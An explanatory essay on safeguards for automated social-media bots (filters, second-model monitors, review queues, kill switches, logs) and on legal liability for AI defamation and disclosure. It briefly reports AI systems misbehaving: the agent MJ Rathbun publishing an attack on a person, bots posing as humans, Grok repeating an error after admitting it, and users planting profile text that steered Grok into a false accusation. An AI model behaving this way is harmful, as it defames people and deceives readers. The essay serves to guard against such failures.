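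Two bot makers, Kazemi and Higgins, regarded word filters as the least a bot should have. Kazemi called them "just a baseline thing", and Higgins said that keeping a bot from using slurs takes only one more line of code, according to The Outline. *Ethical bot-making* calls word filters crude but still recommends them, because people forgive a bot that unwittingly implies something unpleasant more easily than one that repeats a slur. Some faults need their own fix. For example, Kazemi wrote extra code to reduce the transphobic jokes that his bot @TwoHeadlines sometimes produced.

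Word lists suited bots that built posts from found text or random dictionary words, because their most likely serious failure was posting a slur. But a language model can defame someone without using any offensive words. A list of slurs would not have blocked Meta AI's comment that it had a child or Grok's "Every damn time". Such a list also misses a slur written with a zero in place of an "o", unless the software converts such characters before checking.

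### Classifiers and second models

A classifier can score each draft, for example on how likely it is to be hateful, and the software blocks or holds any draft that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold stops more bad posts but also more harmless ones.

nostalgebraist used Frank's classifiers to choose among drafts, which is a different job. Ranking always produces a winner, so if all the drafts are bad, a bot that only ranks will publish one of them. To prevent that, the operator needs a classifier that can reject the whole batch.

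An operator can have a second language model check the draft by asking it specific questions, such as whether the draft accuses anyone of anything. This can catch a polite accusation that a classifier for abusive language would pass. The second model needs the finished draft, because the request alone may look harmless. It also needs the thread and any sources the bot used, since otherwise it can assess only how the draft sounds.

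Anthropic's 2026 figures for the model that checks its coding agent give a rough idea of current error rates. The model missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. If an operator ran every post through two checks with these error rates, and their mistakes were independent, about 3% of bad posts would pass both (0.17 × 0.17) and about 0.8% of harmless posts would be held. But two language models have learned from much of the same text and tend to miss the same things. If they made identical mistakes, 17% of bad posts would still get through. The mistakes of a word list and a language model overlap less, so combining them may be more useful than adding a second model.

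Checking facts is harder than checking tone. In Wack and Warren's test, a Perplexity model disputed roughly one in six of the Grok verdicts on which it could reach a conclusion. An operator who held back every disputed reply would have to work out which verdict was right in each case, and the other replies could still be wrong.

A judge with web search may also be unable to open the best source. DiResta (2026) describes this problem in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Her bot drafts Community Notes about American elections, but state and local government sites often block automated visitors, so it may have to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats what an official has already published. On election day, officials are too busy to update their websites for every rumor.

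Asking the model to check itself is cheaper and probably weaker. The cautious Columbia agents had to ask "Is this necessary? Is this accurate? Is this safe?" before each post and stay silent if any answer was uncertain. A model that has just invented a date will often judge it accurate for the same reason it wrote it. The Apache Software Foundation similarly says that an agent that writes "no third party material" in its notes on a code change has checked nothing and has produced "a record that looks considered and is not".

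### Queues, approval and vetoes

A filter can discard a suspicious draft or hold it for a person to review. Holding is usually better when the filter makes many mistakes, because the operator can publish the harmless drafts and see what the filter gets wrong. But a reply that waits until the next morning may be useless, and an operator with too many held drafts will start approving them unread. If nobody reviews a held draft, the software can delete it after, say, a day, or publish it anyway, in which case the review queue has only delayed the post.

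Some operators approve every post before it goes out. DiResta's bot looks for requests for notes about elections, and several models sort the requests, write drafts and check each other's work. She then approves each note before it goes to Community Notes volunteers, because the project is at an early stage and "sometimes a bit janky". If enough volunteers rate the note, people with differing political views will also have read it.

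Review by volunteers is slow, and it blocks accurate notes along with bad ones. The Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of the notes in its recent sample, from humans and bots alike, still had no rating. DiResta describes a false rumor that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it, and both people and bots submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. A posting bot that publishes only when reviewers agree is safe, but it often publishes nothing.

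Andy Ayrey, a designer, supervised his well-known bot Truth Terminal, although some people admired it as an AI acting on its own. He fine-tuned a language model for the bot's X account, which began posting in June 2024. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes him as writing that July, "there's no unsupervised posting yet". In October the account promoted a cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose market value passed $150 million within days. After the boom, Ayrey told Agnew in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among alternative continuations of the model's text. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that he admitted the account was semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

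Ayrey's July statement means that he was reviewing the account's posts at that time. It is less certain that he approved the endorsement of GOAT in October, since the word "yet" suggests he expected to loosen his control, and Agnew describes the bot as having limited autonomy to post. If he did approve it, the episode shows that review stops only what the reviewer objects to. Ayrey called the project a study of how ideas spread, so he had less reason than most to reject an outlandish post.

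Operators can also generate posts long before they appear, which leaves time to review them. *The future of @gptupaguy, and my plans for summer 2021* (2021) describes a hobby bot that posted one-line descriptions of imaginary people, written by the early language model GPT-2. In May 2021 its operator had more than 2,000 posts in the queue, enough for one an hour until late August. At five seconds each, a person could read all of them in under three hours. This works only for a bot that doesn't reply to anyone, and events can make a queued post inappropriate before it appears. For example, a harmless joke written in May about a man who loves fires could be cruel if it appeared during a wildfire in August.

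With a shorter delay, such as an hour, the operator can veto a post before it appears. The bot can keep posting when the operator is away, but many posts then go out unread. If the bot posts evenly around the clock and the operator checks the queue four times a day, the operator can veto only the posts written in the hour before each check, about one in six. A veto therefore suits a bot that runs only while its operator is at a desk.

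Safeguards that depend on a person can wear that person out. nostalgebraist has thought about rebuilding the bot Frank with a better model but never felt excited enough to do it, largely because the original project was "so exhausting by the end". nostalgebraist doesn't say how much of the exhaustion came from moderation. Still, operators should choose an amount of daily reading that they will find bearable after a year.

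### After a post is public

EU law has required a bot label on some AI-written text since August 2026, but a label is easy to crop out of a screenshot. Operators can also give people a way to reach them, which is at least as useful. *Ethical bot-making* recommends making this easy and obvious, since people may feel less hurt when they know someone is paying attention. For six days after the agent MJ Rathbun attacked him, Shambaugh didn't know who could turn it off. An operator who wants to stay anonymous can still give an email address that sends an alert to their phone. A contact address won't help someone who never learns that the post exists.

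Posting limits reduce how many bad posts a bot can send, though they can't prevent the first one. Robot J McCarthy sent two and a half million tweets, which would have taken about 137 years at fifty a day. The same limit on each of Yannic Kilcher's ten bots would have held them to a total of 500 posts a day instead of about 15,000. The limit belongs in the script that sends posts, because an instruction to post sparingly relies on the model to keep count. Operators also shouldn't rely on the platform's own limit, which is usually much higher than one person can supervise.

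An alert can notify an operator who isn't watching the bot that something has gone wrong. A hobbyist can't afford a round-the-clock monitoring team like the one xAI promised in May 2025, but a short script can check replies to the bot and send a message when one contains a word such as "wrong" or "delete", or when a post suddenly gets far more attention than usual. Users told Grok several times that it had misidentified the woman in the screenshot, so such an alert would probably have gone off early. It would be less useful on Moltbook, where readers rarely object to unsafe posts. A false statement that everybody believes also won't trigger an alert unless it spreads widely.

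Logs let an operator find out what happened. A useful log records the full context, the model used, the version of the persona file, every draft, the result of each check and the name of anyone who approved the post. The program that calls the model should write the log and keep it where the bot can't change it. OpenClaw agents also keep daily notes, and the default rules have them document their mistakes, but the model chooses what goes into those notes. A full log kept outside the bot's control could have settled whether MJ Rathbun acted alone. Logs don't prevent harmful posts by themselves. They may also contain private messages, so the operator has to decide when to delete them.

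Operators need a way to stop the bot from a phone, since they will often be away from their computer when the bot fails. The simplest is a switch on a private web page that the posting script checks before every post. Messaging an agent to stop is less reliable, because the model may misinterpret the message. The switch has to stop publication as well as writing, or a bot with 2,000 queued posts could keep posting for months after its operator turned off the model. As a backup, the operator can revoke the account's access token in the platform's settings, which works even if their own machine has frozen. They should test both methods before the bot goes live. Someone also has to decide to use these controls, and in July 2025 xAI could have paused Grok hours before it did.

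A person should write the correction, because a bot can post an admission of error and then repeat the error, as Grok did in July 2025. Posting the correction quickly also helps. The Columbia Journalism Review cites a study in which posts with a visible Community Note received fewer likes and reposts, and Martin Saveski, one of the researchers, says that earlier notes do more to limit further engagement. An operator's own correction may not spread as well as a note attached to the post, so the operator should also reply directly to the people whose questions the bot answered badly.

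### A setup for one person

Suppose one person runs a small bot that answers questions about growing vegetables. It replies only to people who mention it, about 40 times a day. The bot can't edit its persona file or its rules, and it keeps no memory between threads. A separate script holds the account's token. The script checks each draft against a word list, runs a name check, and uses a second model to check the remaining points. The numbers are reasonable starting points that the operator would adjust after a few weeks.

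| What the checks find | What the script does |
|---|---|
| An answer about growing vegetables, with none of the problems below | Publishes it immediately |
| A person or business, by name or by recognizable description | Holds it |
| Advice on pesticides or on whether something is safe to eat | Holds it |
| A claim to human experience, such as "I grew these last year" | Holds it |
| A request to repeat or translate somebody's text | Holds it |
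| Insults anywhere in the thread | Holds it |
| A check that failed to run | Holds it |
| A slur in the draft | Discards it and records it |

Held drafts go to the operator's phone, and the script deletes any not approved within a day. If the script holds one draft in ten, the operator has four to read each day. This would take about three minutes if each draft took 48 seconds, the time Beck and colleagues' checkers spent on each table. The operator also reads five randomly chosen published replies every evening, because the held drafts don't show what the checks miss.

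If one draft in 1,000 is harmful, the bot writes about 15 harmful drafts a year. A second model with the error rates of Anthropic's check would let two or three through. It would hold the other 12, along with about 58 harmless ones, on top of those the name check holds. Those error rates come from checking coding commands, so the results for public posts could be much better or worse.

The script allows no more than six replies an hour. It stops the bot, alerts the operator and waits for them to restart it if any of these things happens:

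- The bot reaches its hourly limit twice in a row.
- The word list discards two drafts in an hour.
- Two different people reply that an answer is wrong or dangerous.
- Somebody or something changes the persona file or the rules.

One complaint, or a post with twenty times the usual number of views, triggers an alert but leaves the bot running. Two trolls could shut the bot down by complaining together, but a few hours of needless downtime would matter little for a bot that posts about vegetables.

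After a bad post, the operator has a plan for the first hour:

1. In the first five minutes, turn off the switch and check that the queue is empty. If anything still goes out, cancel the token.
2. By ten minutes, save the post, its replies and the log, then delete the post.
3. By twenty-five minutes, search the bot's earlier replies for the same mistake and delete those too.
4. By forty-five minutes, write a correction and contact anyone the post named or advised. If it accused someone, say that the accusation was unfounded without repeating the details.
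5. Use the remaining time to look for the cause, and leave the bot off if it isn't clear.

Suppose a user asks where to buy cabbage seedlings, in a thread where a stranger has claimed that Dawson's Nursery sells diseased plants. The bot drafts "Avoid Dawson's. Their seedlings carry clubroot." The draft contains nothing on the word list, and the second model passes it because it counts the stranger's comment as support for the claim. But the name check finds "Dawson's", so the script holds the draft for the operator. The operator sees that the comment is the only evidence, rejects the draft, and writes a reply about how to check a seedling's roots for swelling before buying it.

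A week later, another user asks how to get rid of diseased potato stems. The bot suggests drying them and burning them in the garden, although the town banned garden fires in April. The draft contains no name, pesticide or claim to experience, and the second model doesn't flag it because burning is common advice in older gardening books, so the script publishes it.

Suppose a bot gives a user advice about having a bonfire at 7:10, and at 7:42 somebody replies that the advice is dangerous and that fires are now illegal. The operator gets an alert on their phone and stops the bot at 7:46, 36 minutes after it posted. They then search its earlier replies and find that it gave the same advice to two other people, the first of them nine days ago, so it took nine days to stop the bot after the first bad reply. The operator deletes all three replies, posts a correction under their own name and writes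 to all three users, one of whom has already had the bonfire. Before restarting the bot, they add fires and local rules to the list of topics on which the script holds back replies.

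## Who answers for what a bot posts

Knowing who caused an unattended bot's false accusation and who could have prevented it does not settle who is legally liable for damages. In August 2026, for example, X users planted text in their profiles that caused Grok to falsely accuse Elon Musk, and xAI could have prevented the accusation by checking the finished reply before it was posted.

### Four parties, three questions

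| Party | How it may cause a bad post | How it could prevent one | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Writes the persona file and lets the bot publish | Hold risky drafts, stop the bot | The most obvious defendant |
| Model provider | Trains a model that invents facts | Improve the model, cut off a customer | Uncertain when a customer publishes the text |
| Platform | Encourages certain posts | Limit or remove the account | Probably protected when it only hosts the bot |
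| Outsider | Plants text for the bot to repeat | Refrain from doing so | Liable for their own words, if anyone can find them |

Liability requires more than causation. A model provider's training contributes to every post, but the provider usually can't see where a customer publishes the text. The same corporate group operates Grok, provides its model and runs the platform where it posts, so the group can't shift the blame to another company.

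HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026), an article from a Berlin internet research institute, distinguishes responsibility for a particular statement from responsibility for running a system that can produce harmful ones. It suggests that responsibility for the system may suit cases like MJ Rathbun's better, because no human decided what the agent would say. Defamation law, however, deals with particular statements, so a victim has to start with what the bot posted and then show what the operator did wrong in running it.

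A bot can't be the defendant because it isn't a legal person. According to Masnick, Frye and Cushing, in *negligence*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, a US appeals court took a similar view of hacking law in August 2026, ruling that a person, not the AI agent, gains access to a computer. The difficulty is then working out which person that is. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense to a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

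### What a defamation claim requires

The details vary between US states, but a person suing for defamation generally has to show five things:

1. The statement is false and presents itself as fact.
2. It is about the person or company suing.
3. At least one other person received it.
4. It harms the subject's reputation.
5. The publisher was at fault.

Suppose the vegetable bot had published its draft "Avoid Dawson's. Their seedlings carry clubroot" when the nursery's plants were healthy. The post would make a false factual claim, name the business, be visible to customers, and could cost the nursery sales. These four elements don't depend on whether a person wrote the post or reviewed it before publication. It also matters little whether philosophers think a bot can assert anything, because courts ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words.

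Fault is the difficult element because the operator never saw the sentence. A private person or small business usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning the publisher failed to take reasonable care. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### Whether not looking is negligent

The argument that the operator was negligent has four steps:

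1. Anyone who publishes statements about people must take reasonable care to get them right.
2. The operator knows that language models sometimes invent damaging claims.
3. Holding and reading the drafts that name people would cost the operator little.
4. An operator who publishes those drafts unread has therefore failed to take reasonable care.

If this is right, not having seen the sentence doesn't excuse the operator, just as not having seen the pedestrian doesn't excuse a driver who closed their eyes.

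The main reply is a Georgia court's decision in Walters v. OpenAI. A journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was false and never published it. Walters sued, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning. The plaintiff, Walters, argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would invent things. The court replied that this standard would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took". Knowing that you can make mistakes doesn't make you negligent, since a newspaper editor also knows that some stories will contain errors.

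The four-step argument is that a particular, easy precaution was missing, not that running a bot is negligent in itself. Walters offered no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have used, but the nursery's lawyer could show that a simple name check would have held back the post.

The third step therefore matters most, and it is true of some bots but not others. A person could read a few drafts a day about local businesses if the bot held them for review, but nobody could read every private answer from ChatGPT. Grok falls in between, since xAI could review accusations against named people but not every reply.

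An operator might also reply that hardly any hobbyists review their bots' drafts, so skipping review meets the usual standard. Goldman's blog notes that the court gave weight to industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets for itself. But common practice isn't always a defense to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although tugs didn't generally carry them. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the operator with other bot hobbyists or with people who publish claims about businesses.

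The argument is weaker when a public figure sues. The US Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, although deliberately avoiding the truth can help to prove it. An operator who never reads a bot's posts has no doubts about any particular sentence, so the rule gives operators some reason not to read them, but this protection weakens once somebody complains.

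### Starbuck's suits and the effect of a warning

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies over what their AI systems said about him. He filed the first suit in April 2025, after Meta's AI falsely connected him with the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). Starbuck and Meta settled that August, leaving no ruling for other courts to follow, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

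Robert Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, and in July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck alleges 22 false statements, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of rape. All of them came after two letters he sent to Google, on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

Those letters may show that Google knew about the problem. When the case began, the law professor Eugene Volokh explained in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that actual malice depends on what the company knew, not on the AI. A company might meet that test if it keeps publishing false statements after its executives and lawyers learn of them.

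Starbuck still has to connect this knowledge to the right people because, as Adams explains, he must eventually prove that those responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. She would not assume at this stage that Google's legal department, which received the letters, had no such responsibility. The connection would be much simpler with a one-person bot. If the nursery told the operator that its plants were healthy and the bot repeated its claim anyway, the operator would be the only person who could have stopped it.

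Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He alleges that Google's AI said it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had an "engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) presents this as a chatbot allegedly providing evidence against its maker, but a chatbot can invent a user count or a confession as easily as a criminal conviction. Adams accepted the allegations because at this stage Delaware judges ask only whether a claim is possible. Google's internal records should provide better evidence.

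The decision leaves open whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google agreed to assume that it can for this motion only. Claims Journal (2026) also notes that Adams put off several issues that no court had faced before.

### Suits over search summaries

Several other plaintiffs have sued over the AI Overviews in Google's search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, customers canceled contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general. No such lawsuit existed. The lost contracts could help Wolf River prove harm, whereas Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

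James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says Google's summaries falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges further false statements, made as late as 28 September, about sixteen months after he says he first complained. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice.

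Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google argues in Keene's case that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact. A similar argument succeeded in Walters's case, but Riehl was unusually well informed. He had seen the warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes Walters's objection that a neighborhood gossip can't avoid liability by first saying "I don't know if this is true or not". In Keene's case, the parties still dispute whether a disclaimer appeared.

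The Munich court that ruled for two publishing companies in May 2026 rejected a similar defense from Google. Connor, reporting for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says Google argued that users could check the links, but the judges treated its AI summary as a self-contained statement. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* adds that after the companies sent a formal warning, a search still returned much the same claims. Google said it would appeal.

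The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine AI defamation claims in US courts as of June 2026. The two newest allege that an AI exaggerated the accusations in real documents, which is also a common complaint against newspapers. Most of the US cases have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, often before any important ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*.

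### The Hamburg order over a Grok post

Of the cases described here, only one concerns a post that a bot published on a social network:

| Case | Where the statement appeared | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Private answer | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Private answers | Settled, August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Private answers | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
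| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Search summaries | Suit filed, March 2025 |
| Keene v. Google | Search summaries | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | Search summaries | Injunction, May 2026; Google planned to appeal |
| Campact v. xAI, Hamburg | Public post | Temporary injunction, September 2025 |

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied to a German user on X with a list of organizations that it said depended heavily on state money. The list included Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Campact found the statement because the exchange was public. The target of a false answer in a private chat may never find out about it.

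The Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI not to repeat a claim that Grok had posted about Campact's funding (LG Hamburg, 2025). The court held that AI authorship made no difference. Readers would not discount the post for being written by AI, because Grok described its statements as based on facts. xAI had also adopted the statements as its own by presenting them on an account it operated. Because the claim threatened Campact's reputation, xAI had to support it, but it offered no evidence about the funding.

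The order is a temporary injunction, and the published text lists its finality as unknown. xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation but doesn't have to pay Campact damages. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of injunction, so the court didn't need to decide whether xAI had been careless.

An injunction is especially useful against unattended bots because the victim doesn't have to show what the operator knew. But it comes too late for people who have already read the post. Grok's reply was still online when the court issued its order 48 days later. The court's reasoning about the account's operator also seems to cover a hobbyist who rents a model, though the case didn't involve one.

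### Section 230

In the United States, a defendant may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites and their users from liability as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a person posts a libel on X, the victim can generally sue that person but not X. The protection does not cover anyone who is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

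Many lawyers think a company that generates false text has created it and so gets no protection under Section 230. Volokh and Bambauer take this view in *Can AI Libel You?*. The opposing argument is that a model only rearranges what other people have written. This argument is most plausible when a summary closely follows one source, and least plausible when the accusation appears in no source. Google did not raise Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit, so the decision on that motion doesn't help settle the question.

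The law's effect on a posting bot depends on who is being sued:

- **A platform that hosts somebody else's bot** has the strongest claim to protection. It may lose some of this if it helps to shape the posts, as Moltbook did when its instructions suggested topics to agents.
- **xAI** has a much weaker claim over Grok, because its own model writes the replies.
- **A hobby operator** could argue that the model provider supplied the words. But the operator wrote the persona file and set the bot to post, so a court could find them partly responsible for creating the text.
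- **A model provider** could argue that its customer created the post, though its model chose the words.

Even a defendant with a good Section 230 defense may have to spend more on the case. In *section 230*, another collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Beadon report that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in August 2026 that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. They point out that the law's main benefit had been ending weak cases early.

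### Disclosure laws

A bot's operator can also break the law with an accurate post by hiding that an AI wrote it. Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the Act to allow extra time only for another duty in Article 50, which requires companies with AI systems already on the market to mark their output in a form that software can detect.

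Text is exempt from the labeling requirement if it has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that takes responsibility for its headline bot but lets it publish unchecked must therefore label the headlines. A second model's approval does not count as human review. The exemption removes only the duty to label, so a newspaper that reviews a false accusation and publishes it anyway can still face a defamation claim.

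The rule leaves out many hobby bots. It applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. It also covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, which would include posts by an election bot but probably not posts by a bot that invents cheeses. A separate rule in Article 50 covers AI systems that interact directly with people. Companies must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small businesses.

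California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, but only if the operator intends to deceive that person about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot complies. The law applies only on sites with at least ten million US visitors in most months of the year, and platforms have no duty to enforce it.

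That law would not cover most of the false claims these bots make about themselves. The Zurich team's bots posed as humans to change people's opinions, but most of those opinions had nothing to do with a purchase or an election. The law also requires intent, and an operator who never expected the bot to invent a life story may not have had it.

### Rules of model providers and platforms

Companies' terms of service often go further than the law. Under OpenAI's terms, customers "must evaluate Output for accuracy", as quoted by AEI, an American think tank. The terms also call for human review where appropriate before customers share the output, and prohibit passing it off as human work. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is stricter about news. Customers who automatically generate and publish journalistic content for the public must have a qualified professional review it first and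 must disclose the use of AI. Google prohibits customers from trying to deceive people by claiming that generated content is solely human work.

These rules bind customers, and a provider can enforce them by closing an account. But the provider usually sees requests for text, not the finished social media profile, and can't easily tell whether a person read a draft before posting it. An operator who runs an open model at home has no account for the provider to close.

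Platforms can see the posts, and their rules concentrate on identification and unwanted contact:

- X requires bots that use its programming interface to indicate what they are and who is responsible for them. Its automation rules also require written approval for AI bots that reply to people.
- Bluesky's guidance for developers permits a bot to interact only with people who have tagged it, and warns that the company may take down bots that break this rule.
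- Reddit requires developers to get approval before their software uses its data interface. Individual forums add their own rules, and r/changemyview already prohibited undisclosed AI comments when the Zurich team began.
- English Wikipedia requires volunteers to approve a bot before it edits, and holds the operator responsible for its edits. In March 2026 its editors also banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions.

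None of the four requires a person to read every post an approved bot makes. Wikipedia comes closest, because volunteers examine what a bot will do and can block it if it does something else.

Enforcement depends on noticing the bot. Registering a bot makes it easy to supervise, but a dishonest operator can skip registration and have software operate an ordinary account through a web browser. The Zurich team, for example, finished its experiment despite the forum's rule.

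### When nobody knows the operator

A victim can't sue an operator they can't identify. MJ Rathbun's operator admitted that they "did not review the blog post prior to it posting", which would be useful evidence of negligence if the operator's name were known. The Shamblog reports that Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

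GitHub's terms allow an automated account only if a human accepts responsibility for it and provides a valid email address. This rule was already in place, but it did not give Shambaugh the person's name. An email address doesn't necessarily reveal who someone is, and neither does the X account linked to a Moltbook agent.

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account records. If the platform has only an internet address, the victim needs a second order for the internet provider. Courts also protect anonymous speakers. Under Delaware's 2005 decision in *Doe v. Cahill*, a person suing for defamation must first produce enough evidence to support the parts of the claim within their control. MLRC's *Digital Review September 2025* (2025), from a media lawyers' organization, describes how such protection can help legitimate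 speakers, such as social media users who had criticized immigration raids. They challenged demands for their identities, and a magistrate judge ordered Meta not to comply while the challenge continued.

The same safeguards slow down the victim of a bot, who in many US states has only a year to sue for defamation. If the operator used several model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, the victim may need records from each of them. The operator may also live in another country or have no money to pay damages.

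A platform can suspend a bot's account or remove its posts if it decides they break its rules, even without knowing who operates the bot. This would not compensate the victim, and an agent with its own website, like MJ Rathbun, could keep publishing there until the company hosting the site acted too.
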